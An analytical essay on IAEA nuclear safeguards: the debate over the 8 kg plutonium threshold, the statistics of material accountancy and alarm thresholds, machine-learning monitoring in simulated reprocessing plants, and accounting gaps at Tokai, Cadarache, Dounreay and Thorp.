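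Their case rests largely on the American weapons programme. The Nagasaki bomb contained 6.1 kg of plutonium and exploded with the force of about 20,000 tonnes of TNT, or 20 kilotons. Cochran and Paine estimated that the same design with 3 kg would still have produced about one kiloton, enough to devastate a city centre. In 1951 the United States tested two devices that each yielded about a kiloton, one with only 1 to 2 kg of plutonium and the other with 5 to 6 kg of high-enriched uranium.

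These tests show what experienced American designers could do six years after Nagasaki, but they are weaker evidence about a country's first bomb. Even Cochran and Paine estimated that a designer with low technical capability would need 6 kg of plutonium for 20 kilotons, and processing losses could account for some of the gap between 6 kg and 8 kg. The gap is much wider if the state has better designers or accepts a smaller explosion.

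They thought inspectors should plan for both possibilities. Safeguards apply to technically advanced countries such as Japan and Germany, and much weapons information had become public. They also objected to adding an allowance for losses, since a state could recover much of the scrap. They thought the threshold should be well below the amount needed for a bomb, because a state could take a little from each of several plants.

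The threshold also affects how soon inspectors become alarmed. Cochran and Paine imagined a plant that each year reports another 15 kg of plutonium stuck in its equipment and can measure it to within 10%. After five years the uncertainty would be 7.5 kg, close to the existing threshold. It would exceed a 1 kg threshold in the first year, and the IAEA would then have to ask the operator to stop and clean out the equipment.

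Bruno Pellaud, then head of the agency's safeguards department, replied in September 1994 that repeated reviews had not shown enough reason to change the values. He said the reviews had taken into account the mass and isotopic make-up of the material, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of inspections. He added that inspectors have some chance of detecting the loss of any amount, including amounts below 8 kg.

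Suppose a store holds 100 cans, each with 1 kg of plutonium, and inspectors open eight at random. If the state has emptied eight cans, the inspectors have a 50% chance of finding at least one of them. If it has emptied four, their chance is 29%. Pellaud was right that the chance of detection does not drop suddenly below 8 kg, but a state that needs only 4 kg faces a much lower risk of detection than the inspectors planned for. To restore the 50% chance, they would have to open 16 cans.

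Cost was part of the argument. David Kyd, an IAEA spokesman, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 1994 that the agency had known for some time that its estimates were too high. He said that its member states set the benchmarks, and that lower ones could easily double the $68 million the agency spent on inspections each year. A representative of British Nuclear Fuels, which ran reprocessing plants, accused the critics of wanting to shut down her industry.

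Weapons experts disagreed about how far to lower the plutonium figure. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the US government, favoured 4 kg or somewhat less. Carson Mark, who had led weapons design at Los Alamos, accepted that sophisticated designers could use less than the official amount but doubted that terrorists could. He thought announcing a lower standard would be a mistake.

The argument has changed little since then. In Al Jazeera's *Iran nuclear deal* (2021), the IAEA's head of media answered renewed criticism by saying that the agency can detect diversions smaller than one significant quantity. Henry Sokolski, whose research centre had called the values "dangerously obsolete", wanted the agency to cut them by more than half and inspect at least twice as often. In *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, Moore (2025) notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for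 plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. He estimates that the IAEA would need about twice as many inspections if it used 4 kg, which would be hard for an agency he considers chronically underfunded.

Eight kilograms of plutonium is defensible as a planning value that member states chose partly with cost in mind, but it is a poor guide to the minimum a capable state would need. An IAEA statement that it has met its inspection goals therefore gives weaker assurance against the diversion of 4 kg than of 8 kg.

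### Longer deadlines for some states

The conversion times assume that any state might already have hidden plants ready to process stolen material. From the late 1980s, the IAEA built this assumption into its Safeguards Criteria, which set how often and how thoroughly to inspect each type of facility. States with large nuclear industries and good records complained that inspectors came too often.

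The wider access under an additional protocol allowed the agency to treat such states differently. If it finds no sign of diversion, secret production or undeclared material in a state with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a protocol, it may draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful activities. It first did so in 1999, and it reviews each conclusion every year.

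A state without a hidden reprocessing plant cannot turn spent fuel into weapon parts within three months, because it would have to build the plant first. The IAEA therefore extended the timeliness goal for spent fuel at reactors in these states from three months to a year. Larrimore, a retired agency official who helped write the Safeguards Criteria, explains in *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective* that the agency expected to detect secret preparations for reprocessing, and describes the extension as the only change to the timeliness goals in 40 years.

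By August 2014 the IAEA was applying customised plans, called state-level approaches, in 53 states with the broader conclusion. To make one, analysts identify technically plausible routes the state could take to acquire material for a weapon, then decide which steps to watch most closely. They consider factors such as the state's nuclear industry, accounting system and cooperation with inspectors. Inspectors visit some facilities less often or check them less thoroughly, though remote monitoring and short-notice visits can partly compensate. For states without the broader conclusion, the Safeguards Criteria were to remain the main basis for inspecting declared facilities.

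The IAEA defended this as a better use of its inspectors. The amount of material under safeguards had grown by 14% in five years, and following the same checklist everywhere meant some work added little. The agency promised that material accountancy would remain central to safeguards and that inspectors would still concentrate on the most sensitive plants and materials.

Critics doubted that the agency could rule out hidden plants with enough confidence. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, noted that the IAEA's own director of safeguards had conceded that the additional protocol could not guarantee the discovery of every undeclared activity. He also saw signs that the agency was weakening accountancy when it should have been improving it. His objection is serious because the longer deadline depends on the judgement that no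 hidden plant exists. If that judgement is wrong, a state could have up to a year to use diverted spent fuel before inspectors are due to notice the loss.

For declared material, the agency has at least a rough quantity and deadline for detecting a loss. Larrimore notes that when the agency turned to undeclared activities, it had no equivalent standard for how often to look for them or how soon it should find them.

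Outsiders also have less information to judge the new approach by. Heinonen (2017), writing for FDD, a Washington research institute, reported that the IAEA's internal guidelines still set minimum quantity and timeliness goals for these states, but that its annual safeguards implementation report no longer showed whether inspectors had met them. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, argues that the agency needs clear and transparent standards for anyone to spot a failing system before it breaks down. The IAEA could publish how often it meets its own deadlines even when it has good reasons to inspect one country less often than another.

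## What statistical theory says accountancy can detect

The IAEA's thresholds and deadlines are goals, and arithmetic largely determines whether inspectors can meet them. Their prospects are good at a store of sealed cans but poor at a large plant that separates plutonium, where better statistical methods have only partly helped.

### How many cans to check

The IAEA uses this formula to estimate how many items inspectors should check:

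n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

Suppose a state would have to falsify at least d of N items to get the amount of material it wants. If inspectors check n of the N items at random, each falsified item has a chance of 1 − n/N of being missed, and the probability of missing all d is roughly (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to b, the accepted chance of missing them all, and solving for n gives the formula n = N(1 − b^(1/d)).

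Suppose a store holds 200 cans, each with 1 kg of plutonium, and a state empties eight of them to get one significant quantity. For a 95% chance of finding at least one empty can, b is 0.05:

n = 200 × (1 − 0.05^(1/8)) = 62.5

Inspectors round up the result and check 63 cans. For the agency's usual planning levels, a 20%, 50% or 90% chance of detection, they would check 6, 17 or 51 cans, so going from 50% to 90% triples the number they check.

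The required sample also grows with the number of cans in the store. If there were 2,000 cans and the state still emptied only eight, inspectors would have to check 625 for the same 95% chance. The formula works for anything countable, including fuel assemblies and AI chips, so finding a fixed number of missing items always takes more checks in a larger stock.

The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise a falsified can when they check one, which is easy if the can is empty. But a state could take 100 g from each of 80 cans instead. A random sample of eight would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 80, but inspectors would need an instrument that could reliably detect a 10% shortfall. If the state took 40 g from every can, inspectors could check any can, but they would have to detect a 4% shortfall. This is why inspectors divide a sample between quick methods and precise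 ones.

An unreliable instrument makes detection less likely. If it identified an emptied can only 80% of the time, checking 63 cans would give a detection probability of about 90% instead of 95%. Inspectors can make up for this by checking more cans, and with a good instrument and enough time, they can check the whole store.

### Random and systematic error

At a bulk plant, some uncertainty remains even if staff measure all the material. How much remains over a year depends on the kind of measurement error.

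A random error varies unpredictably from one measurement to the next. A systematic error stays the same over a series of measurements, as when a technician calibrates a scale slightly wrongly. Suppose a plant weighs 100 containers, each with 10 kg of plutonium, on a scale with a random error of 1%, or 100 g. Some readings will be too high and others too low, so the error in the total grows only with the square root of the number of containers:

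100 g × √100 = 1 kg

That is 0.1% of the 1,000 kg total. If the 1% error is systematic, every reading is wrong by 100 g in the same direction, so the total is wrong by 10 kg.

Repeating the measurements reduces the random error but leaves the systematic error unchanged. Technicians can correct for part of it by measuring known standards, but some unknown bias remains. A systematic error may persist for the whole accounting period, or it may last only until the next calibration and partly average out over a year of recalibrations.

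Sigma MUF combines these errors into the standard deviation of material unaccounted for (MUF). If the errors in the four parts of the material balance are independent, their squares add up:

sigma MUF² = (error in beginning inventory)² + (error in increases)² + (error in decreases)² + (error in ending inventory)²

The largest error dominates this sum. Errors of 10 kg and 2 kg combine to give 10.2 kg, so eliminating the smaller one would reduce the total by only 0.2 kg. The calculation also has to allow for errors that are not independent. For example, when the same badly calibrated scale weighs material on its way in and out, much of the error cancels.

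For a large plant, the main difficulty is systematic error in measuring the flows of material. In *Improved Material Accounting for Plutonium Processing Facilities*, McSween, Johnston and colleagues (1975) modelled the commercial plants that the American nuclear industry expected to run in the mid-1980s. These plants would have large amounts of material moving through them, while existing plants tended to have large, static stocks. McSween and colleagues concluded that systematic errors would limit measurement the most, and recommended a thorough review of how accurately operators could calibrate their instruments.

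The IAEA has published the uncertainty it expects when a plant closes its balance. One standard deviation is 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.3% for uranium fuel fabrication, 0.5% for plutonium fuel fabrication and 1% for plutonium reprocessing. The agency based these values on operating experience in the 1970s, so a modern plant may do better.

The invented fuel plant with 80 kg of uranium unaccounted for received about 300,000 kg during the year. Its sigma MUF would be 0.3% of that flow, or 900 kg. A plant of this size from which nothing was diverted would show a gain or loss of at least 80 kg in more than nine years out of ten.

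### Where to set the alarm

Evaluators have to decide how large MUF must be before they investigate. Raising this threshold means they investigate honest operators less often but miss more real losses, as Pillay (1989) explains in *Fundamentals of Materials Accounting for Nuclear Safeguards*, a training manual from Los Alamos National Laboratory. Only a smaller measurement error or more data can reduce both kinds of mistake.

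Suppose evaluators accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. If nothing is missing, MUF follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of sigma MUF. Five percent of the curve lies above 1.645 sigma MUF, so they set the alarm threshold there.

If someone removes an amount L, the curve keeps its width but moves so that its centre is at L. For 95% of the curve to lie above the alarm threshold, the centre must be another 1.645 sigma higher. The loss that evaluators have a 95% chance of detecting is therefore:

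1.645 sigma + 1.645 sigma = 3.29 sigma

Smaller losses still have some chance of setting off the alarm. For a loss L, that chance is Φ(L/sigma − 1.645), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. A loss of exactly 1.645 sigma sets off the alarm half the time.

At the invented fuel plant, the alarm threshold would be about 1,480 kg of uranium and the detectable loss about 2,960 kg. If the uranium is enriched to 4%, the detectable loss contains 118 kg of uranium-235, or 1.6 significant quantities. Losing one significant quantity would set off the alarm about 67% of the time, which is useful protection for material that a state would still have to enrich further.

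The IAEA usually chooses a false-alarm rate closer to 1%. This raises the threshold to 2.33 sigma and reduces the chance of detecting one significant quantity at the fuel plant to about 40%.

With the 5% rate, it is possible to calculate how much material each kind of plant or store can handle in one accounting period before the detectable loss exceeds one significant quantity:

| Plant or store | Expected uncertainty | Amount at which 3.29 sigma equals one significant quantity |
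|---|---:|---:|
| Uranium enrichment, below 20% | 0.2% | 11.4 tonnes of uranium-235 |
| Uranium fuel fabrication, below 20% | 0.3% | 7.6 tonnes of uranium-235 |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% | 486 kg of plutonium |
| Plutonium reprocessing | 1% | 243 kg of plutonium |
| Separate scrap store | 4% | 61 kg of plutonium |
| Separate waste store | 25% | 10 kg of plutonium |

The uranium figures assume that the same percentage error applies to the uranium-235. The last two rows show how much the form of the material matters, since 10 kg of plutonium in badly measured waste can create as much uncertainty as 243 kg flowing through a reprocessing plant.

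### Miller's calculation for Rokkasho

The reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in northern Japan would handle far more than 243 kg. Its planned capacity was 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium. In a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute in Washington, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated what accountancy could detect at such a plant. Lyman later reviewed the calculation.

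Miller assumed one physical inventory a year and the IAEA's expected error of 1%. Sigma MUF would then be about 75 kg, and the detectable loss would be:

3.29 × 0.01 × about 7,480 kg = 246 kg

This is more than 30 significant quantities. The alarm threshold would be half that amount, 123 kg, so a state that took 15 significant quantities in a year would have an even chance of not triggering an alarm.

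A loss of 8 kg would barely register. It is about 0.11 sigma, which gives:

Φ(0.11 − 1.645) = 6%

The alarm would go off 5% of the time if nothing were missing, and about 6% of the time if someone had taken 8 kg of plutonium, enough for a bomb. An alarm would therefore be very weak evidence of a diversion of that size. To detect an 8 kg loss 95% of the time, sigma MUF would have to be 8 ÷ 3.29 = 2.4 kg, or roughly 0.03% of the year's plutonium, which would require measurements about 30 times as accurate as Miller assumed. If the error were halved to 0.5%, the smallest loss that would be detected 95% of the time would still be 123 kg.

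According to Lyman, the IAEA acknowledged that it could not meet its goal of detecting one significant quantity at such plants, and adopted a more modest "accountancy verification goal" based on 3.29 sigma. The term did not appear in its 1991 inspection criteria. Lyman writes that some saw the omission as a move towards stricter standards, but that it could also have concealed how little accountancy could detect. The IAEA still compares a plant's sigma MUF with the expected values from the 1970s. A plant can therefore meet the measurement standard even if its annual balance is almost useless for detecting the loss of one bomb's worth of material.

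Lyman also argues that the agency should tolerate more false alarms, as people do at airport security. This would help at the hypothetical fuel plant, where raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% would increase the chance of detecting the loss of one significant quantity from 67% to 89%. It would help very little at Rokkasho, where the alarm would go off 23% of the time after a loss of 8 kg and 20% of the time after no loss.

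Miller's calculation covers only the annual balance. Someone stealing plutonium would also have to get it past cameras and radiation detectors, so 6% is not the overall chance of being caught. Sigma MUF cannot be used to calculate how much those measures add. The calculation is also still a forecast, because Japan had not completed the plant in September 2026, after repeated postponements, according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026).

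### What sigma MUF leaves out

The calculations so far treat sigma MUF as known exactly. In practice, evaluators estimate it, and they traditionally assume that the estimate is correct and that MUF is normally distributed. If the true sigma is one and a half times the estimate, a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms will give about 14%.

An overestimate of sigma is more useful to an operator who wants to hide a loss. If the operator persuades evaluators that sigma is twice its true value, the alarm threshold doubles, and the chance of detecting a loss of 3.29 times the true sigma falls from 95% to 50%. The IAEA therefore estimates measurement error itself, often from years of paired measurements of the same items by operators and inspectors.

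Sigma MUF also excludes clerical mistakes, such as a miscopied figure, and material stuck in the equipment. Pillay's manual treats the stuck material as a separate source of variation that depends on how often and how thoroughly staff clean the plant. Operators can estimate the buildup from the results of past cleanings, but a change in the process can make the estimate wrong.

A large MUF may therefore have an innocent cause that the formula does not include. A MUF near zero does not prove honesty either, because an error can offset a real loss. Statistical theory can give the probability of an alarm if a certain amount is missing, but it cannot by itself give the probability that a state has diverted material. To estimate that, evaluators would also need to judge how likely diversion was to begin with and how likely each innocent explanation is.

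### Closing the accounts more often

Drawing up the balance more often reduces only part of the error in each balance. Less plutonium passes through the plant in a month than in a year, so a 1% error in the flow is a smaller amount of plutonium. But each balance also needs an inventory at the beginning and the end, and the errors in those inventories do not shrink over a shorter period.

Suppose a plant with Rokkasho's throughput has 200 kg of plutonium in its tanks and pipes whenever it closes a balance, and can measure this stock to within 2%, or 4 kg. Two such inventories, with independent errors, add an uncertainty of 5.7 kg to each balance. At a 5% false-alarm rate per balance, the detectable losses would be:

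| Interval between balances | Plutonium processed | Detectable loss, flow error only | Detectable loss, with inventory error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Year | 7,500 kg | 247 kg | 247 kg |
| Month | 625 kg | 21 kg | 28 kg |
| Week | 144 kg | 4.7 kg | 19 kg |
| Day | 21 kg | 0.7 kg | 19 kg |

Monthly balances would be much better than annual ones, weekly balances would add a little more, and daily balances would add almost nothing. Even with daily balances, the plant could not bring the smallest detectable loss down to 8 kg unless it measured its stock more accurately.

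More tests also mean more false alarms. If each weekly test has a 5% false-alarm rate and the results are independent, a plant with no missing material has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Evaluators could raise the threshold to bring the yearly chance down to 5%, but the detectable loss would rise from 19 kg to about 28 kg.

These gains apply to a sudden loss. If a state spreads 8 kg over a year, each week's loss is only about 150 g. When the weekly balances are added together, the inventories between weeks cancel, because one week's ending inventory is the next week's beginning inventory, leaving mainly the error in a year's flow. If that error is systematic throughout the year, the detectable loss is again about 247 kg.

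Better calibration would make a slow loss easier to detect. If the 1% error changed independently each month, perhaps because technicians recalibrated with different standards, the annual sigma would fall from 75 kg to about 22 kg, and the detectable loss to 71 kg, which is still nearly nine significant quantities. Some research aims to improve the instruments. *Data-driven optimization of pixelated CdZnTe spectrometers for uranium enrichment assay* (2025), for example, concerns tuning gamma-ray detectors that measure uranium enrichment. Such improvements reduce sigma MUF substantially only where the instrument contributes much of the total error.

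Frequent physical inventories are also expensive, partly because the plant loses production. McSween and colleagues included that loss in their cost estimates but still recommended formal balances at least every quarter for the part of a reprocessing plant that separates plutonium. They also recommended research into "running inventories", which staff would take without stopping the plant.

A press release from NPPP (2016), a non-proliferation research project at the University of Texas, said that experts had for decades discussed ways to improve safeguards. It attributed the failure to adopt them to cost, the nuclear industry's opposition to intrusive inspections, and governments' concerns about sovereignty.

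### Keeping accounts while the plant runs

Running inventories developed into near-real-time accountancy, in which the operator closes balances at short intervals without emptying the process. Instruments measure the level and density of the liquid in tanks, and staff take samples to find the plutonium concentration. The operator can't directly measure the contents of some equipment, such as the columns that chemically separate plutonium from uranium, so it uses a model to estimate them from the flows and concentrations on either side.

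Pillay's manual describes one model that estimates the stock inside a process by subtracting what came out from what went in. This may be good enough for running a plant, but a balance that relies entirely on such an estimate cannot reveal a loss. If someone had diverted 8 kg, the estimate would count that 8 kg as still inside the equipment.

Near-real-time accountancy can warn of a sudden loss much earlier than an annual balance can, if the operator can estimate the stock well and someone acts on the results. Lyman cites a 2001 paper by British and European officials that described the system at Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant as fully operational. A few years later, a large leak at the plant went unnoticed for months.

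### Looking for a trend

Evaluators can examine a series of balances for losses that are each too small to set off an alarm. They use sequential tests, which carry evidence forward from one balance to the next.

A simple test adds up all the MUF values and checks the total. E. S. Page's test is better suited to a loss that begins partway through the series. Evaluators divide each balance by its standard deviation, subtract a small allowance and add the result to a running score. They reset the score to zero whenever it falls below zero, and raise an alarm if it passes a chosen limit.

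Suppose six monthly results are 0.9, 1.3, −0.2, 1.1, 1.4 and 0.8 sigma. None of them exceeds the single-balance threshold of 1.645. With an allowance of 0.5, the running score goes:

0.4, 1.2, 0.5, 1.1, 2.0, 2.3

If the limit were 2.2, the sixth month would set off an alarm. In practice, evaluators choose the limit so that false alarms are rare enough over the whole series.

If staff overestimate the stock at the end of January, January appears to have a gain and February a loss, even though nobody has moved any material. Evaluators first need to remove this link between successive balances, which they can do with a transformation called SITMUF (standardised independent material unaccounted for). They calculate the current balance they would expect from the earlier ones, subtract it from the actual balance and divide by the remaining uncertainty.

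Sequential tests make better use of the data, but they cannot distinguish a steady loss from the error of a badly calibrated scale. Evaluators can reduce false alarms by allowing for this error, but the test then needs more evidence before it raises an alarm.

### Testing the methods on simulated plants

Reprocessing plants also record temperatures, flows and tank levels to control the process. This process monitoring is usually less accurate than laboratory analysis, but it is nearly continuous. If someone removed solution from a tank, the records might show a sudden drop in its level long before the next material balance. Radiation detectors might also show that the mixture leaving a process no longer matches what went in.

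Operators won't let researchers remove plutonium from a plant to test whether an alarm goes off, so researchers use simulations. *Fully Integrated Safeguards and Security for Reprocessing Plant Monitoring* (Cipiti, Durán and colleagues, 2011) describes a simulator that Sandia National Laboratories developed for this purpose. It tracks 99 chemical elements through a reprocessing plant and has more than a hundred measurement points, to which users can add random and systematic errors. Users can also simulate removing material at many places and compare how Page's test and other methods respond.

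Cipiti and colleagues concluded that combining material accounts with process monitoring and physical security could greatly improve the detection of both sudden and gradual diversion. But many of the plutonium measurements they simulated did not exist in real plants. The version of the simulation they used also treated the separation equipment as a black box that always sent a fixed share of each element in each direction, which made it unreliable for some disturbances in the process. The results are therefore better evidence of what a future monitoring system could do than of how well an existing one performs.

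In *Applied Machine Learning for Simulated Reprocessing Safeguards* (2021), Shoman, Cipiti and colleagues used a later version of the simulator to compare machine learning with Page's test. They hoped that an algorithm could find signs of a loss in cheaper, less accurate measurements. Each dataset contained about 100 simulated operating years of 270 days, and the fuel entering the plant varied from run to run.

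They trained neural networks to predict the normal behaviour of three parts of the plant: the separation columns, an evaporator and a buffer tank. The inputs were simulated measurements of isotopes such as caesium-137 and plutonium-241. If someone removed material, the predictions should no longer match the measurements. A second algorithm, an isolation forest, classified each mismatch as normal or unusual by repeatedly splitting the data at random, since an unusual point takes fewer splits to separate from the rest. The system raised an alarm when enough unusual results occurred within a set period.

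Shoman and colleagues tested four loss scenarios of increasing difficulty, with false alarms fixed at 5%. Under favourable conditions, machine learning detected losses better than Page's test applied to SITMUF. These conditions included plenty of training data, well-chosen alarm settings and no unusual disturbances at the plant. The sensors also had to be calibrated against one another, so that any bias was the same in all of them.

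Without this cross-calibration, machine learning did worse than Page's test and performed very poorly in most scenarios. The networks compared readings from different places, so sensors that were wrong by different amounts could distort the comparison. Plants currently tend to calibrate each sensor separately. Page's test gained little from cross-calibration, because MUF depends on the size of the errors more than on whether the sensors agree.

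The need for data was another serious obstacle. The networks had 100 simulated years of training data, and the isolation forest needed its own data. With fewer years of data, detection fell sharply in the harder scenarios. The networks' predictions also remained less accurate after a temporary disturbance ended, so the networks would probably need retraining while the plant was running. Changing the alarm settings while keeping the false-alarm rate at 5% changed the detection probability for the most sudden loss by 23%.

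Shoman and colleagues ran the two methods under nearly identical conditions, which makes their comparison informative, but the detection rates would not apply directly to a real plant. They drew the measurement errors from normal distributions and used isotope masses with added error instead of full gamma-ray readings. They also did not fully describe the four loss scenarios, so readers cannot convert the results into a detectable number of kilograms. Finally, the simulated losses were fixed in advance, whereas a government that knew the alarm thresholds could adjust its diversion to stay below them.

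The researchers thought machine learning was more likely to supplement traditional accountancy than replace it in the near future. They also expected a system trained at one reprocessing plant to work poorly at another, because the equipment and layout would differ. Each plant would need many years of its own training data, from periods when its operators could be confident that nobody was diverting material.

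## What the records of real plants show

Several bulk plants have reported plutonium gaps far above the 8 kg threshold, and at one plant the running total passed 200 kg. In most of the well-documented cases, investigators later found much of the material inside the plant or traced the gap to a faulty estimate. This took from a month to more than two decades.

### Plutonium stuck in the equipment

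The Plutonium Fuel Production Facility at Tokai, Japan, started up in 1988 to make mixed oxide fuel. Its workers handled plutonium powder in gloveboxes, which are sealed cabinets with gloves built into the walls. Some of the powder clung to the machinery or collected in cracks and corners, where the usual clean-out before an inventory did not reach it. Safeguards specialists call this holdup.

The operator, a government-funded company called PNC, noticed early on that its case was unusually bad. With specialists from Los Alamos, it built an instrument to measure the powder without opening the gloveboxes. Lyman puts the overall uncertainty of these measurements at about 15%. By 1994 the plant's material unaccounted for (MUF) had reached about 69 kg of plutonium. If the 15% is one standard deviation, the uncertainty was about 10 kg, so the IAEA could not have ruled out a loss of 8 kg even if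 the instrument had found all 69 kg in the gloveboxes.

The agency wanted PNC to cut the gloveboxes open, take out the powder and analyse it in a laboratory, but PNC balked. The Nuclear Control Institute, which had published Miller's calculation for Rokkasho, made the dispute public in 1994. Japanese officials then confirmed that the plutonium had built up as dust inside 17 gloveboxes, according to Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994). A PNC spokesman said, "We never expected so much plutonium would remain stuck in the production line," although the company had built a special instrument to measure it.

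PNC spent $100 million to shut the plant, recover the powder and replace old gloveboxes. In November 1996 it announced that MUF was below 10 kg. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) point out in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* that this could still exceed one significant quantity. Even counting only from the public disclosure, the work took more than two years, far longer than the IAEA's goals of detecting a sudden loss within a month and a gradual one within about a year. The plant looks much like the imaginary one in Cochran and Paine's case for a lower threshold.

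A mixed oxide plant at Cadarache, in southern France, twice had trouble accounting for its plutonium. In 2002, inspectors from Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, reported that the annual inventory had left an "unacceptable amount" of plutonium unaccounted for. The eventual explanation, which Euratom accepted in 2004, was that the inspectors' and the operator's measurements differed and that old material had poor records. Lyman reasonably asks why the old material caused no difficulty until 2002.

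The second episode came after the plant closed. The operator expected to find about 8 kg of plutonium in the gloveboxes. By October 2009 the clean-up had recovered 22 kg, and the French Atomic Energy Commission thought the total might reach 39 kg. France's nuclear safety regulator ordered a halt to the dismantling. The operator's estimate of its holdup may have been 31 kg too low, an error of nearly four significant quantities. If someone had removed a similar amount, the estimate would not have revealed it.

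At Dounreay, in northern Scotland, the nuclear material accounts failed to balance for many years. The UK Atomic Energy Authority, which ran the site, blamed the accounting process, while anti-nuclear campaigners cited the figures as evidence that controls were too weak to stop trafficking. Workers dismantling an old fuel fabrication plant later recovered 2.29 kg of high-enriched uranium from a casting line, a lathe, a powder line and disused ventilation ducts. The authority told Nuclear Engineering International that the project team had known about the trapped uranium but could not reach it until dismantling began. The find makes the authority's explanation more credible, but it was less than a tenth of a significant quantity and explained only some of the discrepancy.

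### Scrap that instruments measure badly

Decades of fuel research and production at Tokai also left scrap containing 100 to 150 kg of plutonium, according to press reports from the mid-1990s. Much of the scrap was impure. Plutonium gives off alpha particles, which can knock extra neutrons out of light elements, such as those in moisture. A neutron counter cannot easily distinguish these extra neutrons from the ones it is supposed to count.

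Los Alamos had developed a counter that worked well on clean scrap. On heavily contaminated scrap, its error ranged from 10% to 50%, compared with the 4% the IAEA expects for scrap. At 10%, the uncertainty on 150 kg would be 15 kg, and the smallest loss that inspectors could detect with 95% confidence would be about 49 kg, or six significant quantities. Even at 4%, the smallest detectable loss would be about 20 kg.

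The IAEA wanted PNC to purify the scrap chemically, so that a small sample would represent the whole batch and a laboratory could measure it properly. In 1998 the agency announced a five-year programme to do this. In 2005 Lyman could find almost nothing public about how it went, and neither could Kuperman and colleagues in 2014.

### A gap of 206 kg at a reprocessing plant

The older reprocessing plant at Tokai began work in 1977. In January 2003 Japan's government announced that the plant had extracted 206 kg less plutonium than it should have. The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reported that the plant had by then processed 1,003 tonnes of spent fuel and extracted 6.9 tonnes of plutonium. The gap was therefore about 3%.

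This was a shipper/receiver difference, not MUF. The nuclear power stations that shipped the fuel had used computer codes to calculate how much plutonium it contained. The reprocessing plant cut up the fuel, dissolved it in acid and first measured the plutonium in an input tank. Plutonium that didn't reach the tank was not counted in the plant's material balance, so an evaluator who looked only at MUF would have missed it.

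In April 2003 the science ministry revised the gap to 59 kg. Its explanation, in MEXT's *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003), a report on improvements to the plant's accounting, breaks down as follows:

| Explanation | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---:|
| In liquid waste that bypassed the input tank | 106 |
| Radioactive decay before the fuel reached the tank | 29 |
| Stuck to pieces of metal cladding | 12 |
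| Remaining difference | 59 |
| Total | 206 |

The largest item came from a filter that removed undissolved particles from the solution. Staff washed the filter and sent the washings, which contained plutonium, straight to the waste tanks. The 29 kg was plutonium that had decayed while the fuel waited in storage, which nobody had subtracted from the accounts before 1994. The operator and Los Alamos developed a monitor that measured neutrons from the discarded pieces of cladding.

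The IAEA deserves some credit for the correction. According to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*, the agency and Japan agreed in 1996 on random sampling of the liquid waste, and in 1998 the agency told the Japanese authorities that its measurements differed from the operator's declarations. Independent measurement therefore exposed the error, but the sampling began about two decades after the plant opened, and the public announcement came five years after the results. The ministry expressed regret at how long the correction took.

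Lyman doubts that anyone could know figures such as 12 kg and 106 kg so precisely, because plutonium in cladding and liquid waste is notoriously hard to measure. The ministry described how it arrived at them but gave no error ranges. It considered the remaining 59 kg, about 0.9% of the plutonium processed, reasonable given the errors in measurement and calculation, and the IAEA agreed. A difference of 0.9% is unremarkable for a reprocessing plant, but 59 kg is still more than seven significant quantities.

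Waste also affects the accounts in ordinary years. CNIC's *Data*, a table published by a Japanese citizens' group, lists 1.0 kg of MUF for one Japanese plutonium facility in 2004. It also lists 5.9 kg that the operator moved into retained waste and 4.3 kg that it recovered from waste. A modest error in either waste figure would be as large as the MUF.

### The leak at Thorp

In 2005 a large amount of plutonium left the process at the Thorp reprocessing plant at Sellafield, in north-west England, and nobody was trying to hide it. The event was close to an unplanned test of accountancy.

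Thorp dissolved spent fuel in nitric acid and measured the solution in two tanks, which hung from the ceiling so that staff could weigh them. The design included blocks to stop the tanks swaying, but the builders never fitted them. After 11 years of movement, a pipe feeding one tank cracked and eventually broke. About 83 cubic metres of solution ran onto the floor of a sealed, steel-lined cell. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed*, the UK regulator put the contents at about 22 tonnes of nuclear fuel, including around 160 kg of plutonium. Lyman gives 190 kg of plutonium. The lower figure is about 20 significant quantities.

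The leak began before 28 August 2004, but despite repeated warnings, staff did not find it until 20 April 2005. The gauge that should have shown liquid on the cell floor had been faulty for a long time, and it gave more than 100 low-level alarms in eight months. On 28 August a sample from the floor contained 50 grams of uranium per litre, when it should have contained none. A computer link was down, so the laboratory faxed the result, and nobody entered it in the system until the leak was found. Staff also failed to act on samples containing uranium in November and February.

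The accountants did better, though not quickly. Thorp processed fuel in campaigns, and after each one they compared the material that had arrived in the fuel with what the plant had measured. The difference normally stayed within 0.45% either way. Nuclear Engineering International, summarising the company's inquiry, gives this sequence:

- Around August 2004 the difference for one campaign was 0.59%, slightly outside the normal range.
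- On 17 March 2005 the figure for the next campaign came out at 3%. An independent check confirmed it, but staff suspected an error in the complicated calculations and kept the plant running.
- On 13 and 14 April the final results for two campaigns showed differences of 3.9% and 9%.
- On 15 April someone requested a camera inspection of the cell, with priority over production. Operations managers did not know the reason for the request and put it off over the weekend. The plant shut down on 19 April.

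The discovery came 34 days after the first clear discrepancy. That delay alone was longer than the one-month goal for detecting a sudden loss of separated plutonium. The calculation was also late, arriving almost seven weeks after the campaign with the 3% difference ended on 29 January.

All the staff the inquiry interviewed had believed that a loss this large had to be a paperwork error. They had some reason to, since most discrepancies are errors of some kind. But Kuperman and colleagues warn that operators who face too many false alarms may ignore alarms or switch them off, and the faulty floor gauge at Thorp is a good example. This risk weakens Lyman's case for accepting more false alarms, unless someone has the time and authority to investigate each one.

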